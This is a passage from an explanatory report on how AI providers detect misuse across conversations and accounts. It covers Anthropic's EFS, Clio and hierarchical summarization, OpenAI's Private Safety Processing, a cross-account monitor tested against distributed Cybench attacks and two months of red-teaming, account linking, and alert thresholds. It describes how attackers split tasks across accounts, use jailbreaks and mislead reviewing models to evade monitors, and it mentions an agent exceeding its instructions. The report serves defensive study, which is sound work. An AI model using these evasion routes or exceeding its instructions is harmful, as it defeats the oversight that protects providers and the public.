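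The announcement also gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until EFS was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for about twelve weeks some of Anthropic's largest customers could use Fable without the stored data that Anthropic had called necessary in June. The requirement was more negotiable than Anthropic had implied. The company may have judged these customers to be low-risk, or feared losing them to OpenAI.

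### How the two replacement systems work

Both systems let software examine the content but do not give the provider's staff access to it. They differ mainly in what happens after the software finds something.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in a second version | Customer's cloud account, for 30 days |
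| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the scan reads | Related interactions | A rolling window of prompts and responses, possibly with the model's reasoning |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity of the alert | An alert and metadata, without prompts or responses |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | Harm category, case status and transcript identifiers |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
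| Who decides | OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules | Customer decides how to respond, within Anthropic's usage policy |

With EFS, a request still passes through the usual single-conversation monitors while the model answers. Software then moves the prompt and response to the customer's storage and deletes the temporary copies. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for frontier models, told Metz that the company's software scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute runs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that provider's environment.

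If a scan finds a suspicious pattern, it produces an *EFS alert*. (Anthropic calls this a "Safety Case", a term that elsewhere means a structured argument that a system is safe.) Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert goes to the customer's security team, which reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) says the customer's staff can't read the stored records directly, because EFS keeps them in a protected format. Neither article explains how a reviewer gets from an identifier to a readable conversation. If reviewers depend on the customer's own application logs, a customer with poor logs will receive alerts it can't investigate.

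A customer who holds the encryption keys can log the scanning software's access to the records and cut it off. This doesn't hide the text from the software, which has to decrypt the records to scan them.

EFS applies only to requests through Anthropic's main interface, the Messages API. According to Exame, it does not cover uploaded files, batch results or Managed Agents, a service that runs long agent tasks on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic stores those itself, and keeps Managed Agents transcripts until the customer deletes them, so the gap weakens the customer's privacy more than Anthropic's ability to monitor. The gap is still awkward, because long agent tasks were part of the reason for wanting stored data. When the beta opened, EFS did not yet support Microsoft's cloud service.

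The 30-day duty also remains, but the customer must now meet it. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage, reads, writes and transfers. Turow expected these fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage. Staff time may cost more, since someone has to review the alerts. Anthropic requires EFS for anyone on Amazon Bedrock who wants verified access for cybersecurity work.

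OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and it now refers customers to an appendix of that paper for details of Private Retention.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted content on its own infrastructure, and software reviews flagged content and a sample of requests. OpenAI can move a particular customer to this arrangement even if the customer doesn't want it. This is close to Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI applies it to individual customers and rules out human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as the way to keep offering zero data retention, but it has kept the right to stop offering zero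 data retention.

### Private Inference

In both systems, the prompt sits unencrypted in the memory of the provider's servers while the model processes it, and customers rely on the provider's word that nobody reads it.

OpenAI's Private Inference, in a closed alpha test since November, uses *confidential computing*, which runs the model in an isolated area of hardware that the machine's operator can't inspect. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software running there, which a customer's system can check before it sends anything. This process is called remote attestation. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* notes that Apple does something similar when its Siri assistant sends requests to the cloud.

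If the protected area works as OpenAI intends, the company's staff could not read a prompt even by breaking their own rules. The monitors would also have to run inside it, and OpenAI would learn nothing about a conversation beyond the signal they send out. Engineers would find a faulty monitor harder to diagnose because they couldn't see the inputs that caused its errors.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads this work, argues that such hardware gives stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also names unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a customer who has checked one version must trust or check the next. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the hardware maker, network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. That is more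 parties than with end-to-end encryption, where only the people at either end can read a message.

### Whether 30 days is the right number

Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". That is a reason to keep data for some time, but Help Net Security observes that the company never claims the period has to be 30 days.

A simple model shows what a longer window buys. Suppose a monitor recognises an attack once it has five related steps in view. An attacker who leaves long enough gaps never has five steps inside one window, but has to work slowly. This is how long a 20-step attack would then take:

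| Window | Gap needed between steps | Time for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | more than 1.75 days | about 33 days |
| 30 days | more than 7.5 days | about 143 days |
| 90 days | more than 22.5 days | about 428 days |

The delay to an attacker grows in proportion to the window, with no threshold at 30 days. The amount of stored text grows at the same rate, so choosing a window means weighing months of delay to an attacker against weeks of exposure for everyone else. Even the shortest window would cover an agent that finishes its work in an afternoon. No window helps if an attacker uses accounts that the monitor can't link.

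The 30-day figure most likely comes from habit, since Anthropic and OpenAI both already kept API data for 30 days as standard. Anthropic could justify it better by publishing how many of the attacks it caught would have escaped a seven-day window. It also doesn't disclose how much of the stored 30 days the EFS scan compares. If the scan's rolling window is shorter than the storage period, customers are keeping some data that the scan no longer uses.

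### Customers investigating themselves

Under EFS, the company whose account looks suspicious receives the alert. Whether this is sensible depends on who is doing the harm.

Anthropic reports misuse of stolen keys and says it is hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. A company whose key has been stolen wants to know, and its staff can judge an alert faster than an outsider because they know whether anyone was supposed to be testing the payroll database at 3 a.m. Much the same applies when an employee acts against the company's wishes or an agent goes beyond its instructions, although embarrassment may make the company slow to report its own agent.

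If the customer is itself the attacker, an alert only warns it that someone has noticed. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, and a bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. But the February distillation campaigns ran through resellers, and a reseller that passed the eligibility checks would be investigating its own customers. Anthropic also receives the alert, so it would know that something had happened even if the customer kept quiet. This weakness matters less in OpenAI's system, because OpenAI decides on enforcement itself.

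Separate storage could also hide patterns that span several customers, like those that exposed the February campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise detection across accounts, but they don't explain in their announcements whether the software compares one customer's stored content with another's. If it doesn't, an attacker who uses keys stolen from ten companies may leave only a small trace in each store, and the provider would have to connect the traces through metadata.

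### When no provider employee can read a flagged case

Human reviewers confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and their decisions let a provider measure its monitor's precision. With EFS, Anthropic depends on what customers report.

Suppose customers receive 100 alerts, of which 30 are real. They report all 70 false alarms, because these are annoying, but only 10 of the real cases, because the others are embarrassing. From these reports, Anthropic would calculate a precision of 10 in 80, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%. It might then raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and miss more attacks. Anthropic has also promised not to train classifiers on EFS data, so it can't train the monitor directly on its mistakes in that data.

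Under OpenAI's system, the company may act against an account knowing only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal, but may have to share the confidential content that the system is meant to protect in order to prove it. A law firm, for example, might have to choose between losing access and disclosing a client's documents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time of the preview that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives.

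These losses are limited as long as the provider can still read flagged conversations from other customers. It can test and improve its monitors on those conversations, then run them on data it can't read. This works less well as more customers move to private storage, and even less well if bank traffic differs so much from ordinary traffic that error rates measured on ordinary traffic don't apply to it.

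### Why consumers get less

None of this applies to personal accounts. Zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The June rule changed nothing for individual Claude subscribers because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

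There is a decent argument for treating business and consumer accounts differently. A bank, for example, has signed a contract, passed an eligibility check and hired a security team. An individual can open an account in minutes, and an alert about misuse of that account would go to the suspect. If providers kept no records of consumer accounts, attackers would use those accounts.

This justifies storing and scanning consumers' conversations, but not giving those conversations weaker protection against being read. Software could scan encrypted consumer records, and staff could open only the flagged ones, with each access permanently logged, much as Anthropic promised its business customers in June. Anthropic's Clio tool already goes some way towards this by showing analysts summaries of grouped conversations instead of individual chats.

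Bargaining power probably explains the rest of the difference. More than 100 large companies spent months negotiating the design of EFS, and OpenAI was ready to take their business if they left. Consumers type medical and legal problems into the same models but had no part in those talks. Their position may improve as the technology gets cheaper. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to build private inference and storage for ChatGPT and future consumer devices as well as the API.

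## Finding misuse that spans many conversations and accounts

In 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets around the world. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic later identified the attack by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

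A provider that keeps records can search for such patterns in two ways. It can periodically analyse a large batch of past conversations to find suspicious groups among them, or it can compare each new request with earlier ones before answering. Periodic analysis is cheaper and can find kinds of misuse that nobody thought to look for. Real-time analysis is harder to build, but it can stop an attack in progress.

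### Early detectors of repeated queries

Researchers were keeping histories of queries before chatbots became common. In 2019 Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector to protect image classifiers, which attackers can fool by submitting thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture. The detector stored each customer's queries, measured how far a new query lay from its nearest neighbours, and flagged the account if the average distance was too small. PRADA, from the same year, was designed to detect customers trying to copy a model. It used the fact that distances between an honest customer's queries roughly follow a bell curve, while those between artificially generated queries often don't. Both detectors worked well against the attacks of the time, but they examined each account separately, which left them weak against anyone with many accounts. Attacks designed around such defences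 were also much more successful. In 2023 Feng and colleagues adapted their attacks to several similar detectors and usually got past them.

Misuse of language models is also hard to detect because honest customers send many similar requests too. An insurer may send the same instructions with 50,000 different claim forms. Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of misuse, and the newer methods combine it with a judgement about content.

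### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's tool for periodic analysis is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It takes a sample of conversations and extracts *facets* from each one, attributes such as the language, the number of turns and what the user wanted. Ordinary code counts the turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarises the user's request in at most two sentences and is told to leave out names and other identifying details.

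Another model converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can measure how close two requests are in meaning even if they share no words. Clio then groups the embeddings using *k-means*, a standard method that picks k starting points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

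k can be in the many thousands. Anthropic doesn't publish the values it uses, because they could help someone work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones from outside it, so that it can name what sets the cluster apart. Its instructions are to use names as specific as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites", because an analyst could do little with a name like "Write marketing text".

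Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories for clusters with similar descriptions, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. It then renames each category to match its contents and repeats the process until a manageable number of top-level categories remain. Analysts explore the result as a tree or a map, which they can colour by language, growth rate or the share of conversations that safety classifiers flagged.

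Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, a million conversations would cost about $490, so a large provider could easily afford to process that many every day.

In published results for a random sample of one million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans from October 2024, developing web and mobile apps was the largest category, with more than 10% of conversations. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation and requests for Claude to run Dungeons & Dragons games. A safety team needs to know what ordinary traffic like this looks like to recognise unusual clusters.

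### Privacy checks and their limits

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Its conversation summaries and cluster descriptions both omit private details. Clio also discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any remaining descriptions that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. That fell to about 1.5% after the summary step and to zero in the cluster descriptions. The model that checked for this information had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, so it might have missed an occasional leak. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to descriptions in free text.

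Privacy rules that protect small groups of users also hide small groups of attackers. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* acknowledges that the company therefore uses a different version of Clio for safety work. This version drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final check of the descriptions, and it can link results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. The test on 5,000 conversations covers the research version, while users whose conversations go through the safety version depend on Anthropic's internal access rules for their privacy.

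### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics, and checked whether Clio put each one under the right topic. It did so for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. The researchers gave Clio the list of 20 topics for the final sorting step, which made the task easier than real use, where Clio has to create the categories itself.

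Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute the drop to some overlap between the categories and to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations. The 84% figure is the more relevant one for finding misuse.

People also checked 200 of Clio's summaries of real conversations and found that 96% were accurate. The most common error was leaving out part of a long conversation that covered several subjects, although the model tended to keep the most harmful part. They also found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster clearly did not belong there.

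These tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations. A safety team would also want to know what share of coordinated abuse it finds. Measuring that would require planting networks of fake accounts in real traffic and counting how many Clio found. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent, and that it can't be used to find a single case of extreme misuse, because one case would never form a cluster.

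### What Anthropic found with Clio

Clio revealed one large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. A second cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt structure. In a third case, unusual traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

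Some of these networks varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text. Clio grouped them anyway because it compares meanings.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Staff used the results to adjust the safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US elections that year, Claude picked out conversations related to American politics, and Clio grouped them. Most were harmless. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

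A third use is to find errors in the single-conversation classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They had also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation of it, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

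This method quickly finds errors that would take human reviewers months to find, but only where the classifiers and the model that rates conversations disagree. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the classifiers are themselves Claude models, so they may share some blind spots with the rating model. If both rate a harmful conversation as harmless, the comparison won't reveal it. Human ratings offer some reassurance, since they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's, but on only 200 conversations.

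Anthropic doesn't automatically punish accounts for appearing in a suspicious Clio cluster. Some may be innocent, so authorised staff review the conversations first. This makes mistakes less likely, but it also means that action based on Clio can take hours or days.

### What has been added since

Clio groups conversations by subject, so it can miss an account whose conversations cover different subjects but are harmful taken together. For example, an agent running a propaganda campaign might open social media accounts in one session, write posts in another and reply to comments in a third. To catch such cases, Anthropic developed *hierarchical summarization*, in which a model summarises each interaction and then reads the summaries together to judge the account. Anthropic uses it to monitor computer use and possible hacking. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues present it as promising early research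 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), an outside study, tested this and other forms of monitoring and found agents that operate computers substantially harder to monitor than chatbots.

By August 2025 Anthropic was using both methods alongside investigators, who study the most serious cases, follow hacker forums and compare reports from other companies with Anthropic's own records. The scans in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) came later, and Anthropic says they look for stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. These tools supplement Clio more than they replace it, and all of them examine requests the model has already answered.

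### Comparing requests as they arrive

Brown and colleagues published a cross-account monitor in 2026 that decides whether to allow a request before the model acts on it. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A single-conversation monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A model converts the request and the conversation so far into an embedding, e.
3. The software compares e with the *centroid* of each existing cluster, which is the average embedding of the requests in it. It picks the centroid c with the highest dot product e · c, a standard measure of similarity. If even this value is below a set minimum, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the chosen cluster, and the software updates the centroid.
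4. The software stores the request and its score in the cluster's memory, removes duplicates and sorts the entries by suspicion.
5. It adds up the k highest scores in that memory.
6. If the sum passes a threshold, and at least k earlier entries each score above a minimum, a second model reads the most suspicious entries together with the new request, and allows or refuses it.

The second model also reviews any request that scores high by itself but not high enough for outright refusal. Under its instructions, it should treat related evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, and it should not refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security contests.

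Suppose k is 5, the threshold for the sum is 2.5 and the minimum for each entry is 0.4 (all invented values). Five requests from five accounts score 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. None is suspicious enough to refuse, but together they reach 2.6, so the next request in that cluster goes to the second model. In a cluster of 1,000 harmless requests that each score 0.1, the total is 100, but the top five add up to only 0.5, so no request is redirected. A monitor that summed every score would flag any sufficiently popular subject.

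### Why this is cheaper than reclustering

A provider could in principle rerun a tool like Clio whenever a request arrives, but the cost would be enormous. Brown and colleagues compare the work involved, where N is the number of stored conversations, M the number of clusters and d the length of an embedding:

| Method | Work for each new request | With N = 1,000,000 and M = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recluster everything by comparing all pairs | proportional to d × N² | about a trillion comparisons |
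| Search all stored conversations for the closest ones | proportional to d × N | a million comparisons |
| Compare with cluster centroids | proportional to d × M | 5,000 comparisons |

The values of N and M in the last column are invented. Clio's k-means would need fewer than a trillion comparisons because it doesn't compare every pair, but each pass through the data would still take N × k comparisons, or 5 billion with 5,000 clusters.

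After comparing the centroids, the monitor sorts the results, which adds only a small amount of computation, proportional to M log M. The second model requires much more computation, but only a small fraction of requests reach it. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the single-conversation monitor. The rest waited while the second model processed the evidence.

The design may also let a provider keep less data. The monitor needs the most suspicious entries and a centroid for each cluster, but it could probably work without the full text of every harmless conversation. That would protect privacy considerably better than storing everything for 30 days, although the provider would have less old traffic to search later.

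### How well it worked

Brown and colleagues used test attacks in which a weaker open-weight model directed a stronger one, GPT-5.2, without giving it the full objective. The tasks came from Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. The weaker model solved none of the hard ones alone, but 37 to 40% of them with GPT-5.2's help. Earlier kinds of split attack stayed within one conversation, and a standard monitor usually caught them while the attacker was still gaining access. The distributed version could carry out essentially the whole exploit before the monitor flagged anything.

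The researchers mixed 50 distributed attacks into harmless traffic, mostly recordings of agents doing programming and web tasks, and repeated the experiment five times with different harmless samples. They adjusted the monitor's thresholds on separate data. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement came from the additional evidence rather than a more capable model.

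| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single-conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-conversation, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

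The cross-account monitor is clearly better in both mixtures. In the last pair of rows, it catches the same share of attacks with less than half the false positives. It also catches them sooner. With a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one, it let through 25.4 harmful steps in its slowest detections, compared with 37.2 for the single-conversation monitor.

Still, 25 harmful steps is a lot, and the false positives would be a serious problem on a real service. One of the mixtures contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. About 400 harmless conversations would be refused at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, more than the total number of harmful ones, and about 1,170 would be refused at 4.30%. A large provider has far more harmless traffic per attack, and both monitors caught fewer attacks at a given false-positive rate as the harmless share grew. Brown and colleagues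 say the cross-account monitor's advantage also narrows with scale, although at the settings in the table the gap is about the same in both mixtures.

The choice of harmless traffic probably also makes the results look better than they would on a real service. Real services have customers who test their own systems for weaknesses, and their requests would end up in the same clusters as attacks. The researchers deliberately prohibited hacking exercises in their test policy, and they acknowledge in their instructions to the second model that this can block legitimate defensive work. False alarms would therefore fall heavily on security professionals, who are among the people a provider most wants to help.

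### The two-month attack exercise

The test attacks were not designed to evade this monitor, so the researchers also ran a harder trial. Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. Unlike real attackers, they could see the suspicion scores and how the monitor had grouped their requests. Some of the six had helped write the paper, so the test was not independent.

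Brown and colleagues found two weaknesses in the monitor. Parts of one attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous cases could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, they changed the monitor to draw on a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one, and to rank stored cases by suspicion after removing duplicates.

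The monitor also unexpectedly caught repeated *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), though it wasn't designed to. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but within a single conversation the increase soon levelled off.

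The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which attackers tried to mislead the second model, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues don't give a similar overall figure for the distributed attacks that the monitor was built to catch. They concede that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. The monitor is useful because it makes distributed attacks harder to carry out, but it doesn't reliably prevent them.

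### Linking accounts to one operator

The cross-account monitor groups requests by content, so it works without information about who owns each account. But once it flags a suspicious cluster, the provider has to decide which accounts belong to the attacker. If the provider closes only the account whose request it refused, the attacker can keep using the others.

Providers link accounts through payment details, network data such as internet addresses, and behaviour such as timing and repeated prompts. Each kind of evidence can mislead:

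| Shared trait | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Cards are harder to obtain in bulk than email addresses | A family or employer pays for several people |
| Internet address | One person's accounts often use the same connection | An office, university or mobile network shares an address |
| Timing | A script may run many accounts on one schedule | Shift workers, or apps that run jobs at midnight |
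| Prompt wording | A network may reuse one template | Customers use the same app or copied the same tutorial |

A calculation with invented numbers shows why providers combine several signals. Suppose the odds that one person runs two randomly chosen accounts are 1 to 1,000,000. Suppose also that a shared address is 1,000 times as common among pairs run by one person as among other pairs, and a shared card 100,000 times as common. A shared address alone raises the odds to only 1 to 1,000, and a shared card alone to 1 to 10. Together they raise the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of one person running both accounts.

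This multiplication assumes that, among unrelated accounts, sharing a card is independent of sharing an address. The assumption fails for two colleagues in one office whose employer pays for both accounts. They match on both signals because they share an employer, and the calculation would treat them as one person. A provider can reduce this error by giving less weight to traits that many accounts share, since an address used by 5,000 accounts is much weaker evidence of a common owner than an address used by two.

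Mistakes can also spread through links between accounts. If software links account A to account B through a shared card, and account B to account C through a shared address, it may treat all three as one network. One busy university address could then place hundreds of students in a group that contains a single fraudster.

Such errors are serious because providers punish coordination itself. In the role-play case, Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic removed the accounts because they were coordinated, and that it generally doesn't ban an account for a single piece of explicit content. If a provider mistakenly links an innocent user to such a network, that user could lose an account over conduct that would not otherwise have led to a ban.

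Resellers are the hardest case because a single reseller account may carry requests from hundreds of unrelated customers, and one customer's requests may be spread over dozens of the reseller's accounts. Software for doing this is easy to find. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI services into separate interfaces for other software. These projects contained 1,588 routes to a model, of which 304 could choose or rotate between accounts.

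A provider that finds a reseller's network can reasonably close all of it, since reselling usually breaks the rules. But it can't assume that everyone using the network took part in the activity that led to its discovery, as the mixed traffic in the February distillation campaigns showed.

Stolen keys create the opposite problem, because the provider has to separate two users of one account. The provider can compare the account's current activity with its past activity, and Anthropic lists unusual spikes among the signs it looks for. A customer that has just launched a popular product also produces a spike, so the provider should check with the customer before shutting off the key.

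## Setting the threshold that triggers action

A monitor's precision is far lower when harm is rarer than the 1% assumed in the earlier example. Suppose 100 of one million conversations are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9%.

If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). With 90% recall, the false-positive rate makes an enormous difference:

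| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Improving recall barely raises precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 1%.

Researchers who built software to detect break-ins on computer networks met this problem long before AI providers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. Axelsson (2000) compared such software to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprises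 most people because they ignore how rare the disease is. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still did not clearly understand how low the false alarm rate has to be.

### Staged review and automatic action

A provider can raise precision by checking flagged conversations again. Suppose a slower, more accurate monitor reads the 10,089 flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 harmful and 100 harmless conversations remain, which is few enough for people to read, and precision is 46%. Recall falls from 90% to about 86% because each stage can miss some harmful conversations.

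The 1% is optimistic, however. The harmless conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that already look harmful, so the second monitor will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly kept 10% of them, precision would be about 8%.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a project to detect attackers who misuse a computer's own built-in commands. The researchers got far more false positives than they expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They advise against simply making the detector stricter, because it would then miss real attacks, and prefer to have human analysts sift out the false alarms. This is sensible for a security team that watches one company's machines, but a large provider needs automated stages before human review. A provider with 100 million conversations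 a day and a 1% flag rate would have a million flags a day, and would need 5,000 reviewers if each could read 200 a day.

Which actions a provider can safely automate depends on precision and on how much each action would harm an innocent user. At 0.9% precision, it can automatically run a second check, since most users would notice a short delay at worst. If it refused requests automatically at 8% precision, it would wrongly refuse 11 for each one it rightly refused, which is tolerable only if the harm it is trying to prevent is grave and the refusals are a minor nuisance. If it closed accounts automatically at 47% precision, it would punish slightly more innocent people than guilty ones. The provider needs stronger evidence than that before it closes an account, and stronger evidence still before it reports someone to the police.

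### Weighing misses against false alarms

If a monitor's score were a true probability of harm, the best threshold for action would be C_f / (C_f + C_m), where C_m is the loss from a miss and C_f is the loss from a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should act when the probability exceeds 1%.

Most classifier scores are not true probabilities, so the provider has to measure the error rates at several thresholds and compare the total loss from errors at each. The next table compares thresholds for one invented monitor and one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

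| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 10 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 1,200 | **3,000** | 21,000 |
| Loose | 95% | 1% | 5 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 10,500 | **15,000** |

The strict threshold would suit a minor harm such as spam, and the loose one would suit help with a biological weapon. One threshold for every kind of harm would therefore be either too loose for spam or too strict for weapons. (A threshold for withdrawing a faulty model is a separate matter, since it depends on how often the model misbehaves across all users.)

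*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the cost of running a detector and the damage from the attacks it misses. For a provider, the running costs include reviewers' time. If all the conversations in the table took place on one day and reviewers could read 1,500 a day, they could handle the 1,080 flags from the middle threshold but not the roughly 10,000 from the loose one. Reviewers could instead start with the highest scores and work down until the day ends. This would use all their time, but during a wave of attacks, high-scoring cases would fill the queue, and reviewers would stop at a higher score just when more attacks were getting through.

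Google DeepMind weighted different types of error to choose thresholds for *probes* that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless prompts about security, then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set.

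These weights may seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the weights of 50 and 5 mean that one missed attack costs as much as about 1,000 false alarms. In an earlier version, the researchers had given missed attacks a weight of 1, which makes a miss about 200 times as costly. They changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. For one type of probe, the change had these effects:

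| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged (short / multi-turn) | Attacks missed (short / multi-turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.0% / 1.6% | 16.7% / 39.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% / 11.5% | 8.6% / 26.3% |

Catching more attacks also meant more false alarms, and many of these affected people who work in security. This is partly because the researchers chose the threshold using a validation set that, according to their list of datasets, contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. The weight on harmless security prompts therefore counted towards the final test score but did not affect the threshold.

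Anthropic set thresholds differently for its *constitutional classifiers*, which it trains on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set limits on false positives and then chose the pair of thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers, that caught the most *jailbreaks* within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they limited false positives to an increase of 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn conversations and a rate of 5% for single questions. This method doesn't require deciding explicitly how much worse a missed weapons request is than a false positive, but choosing a limit of 0.5 percentage points or 5% still implies a judgment about that.

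### Published error rates

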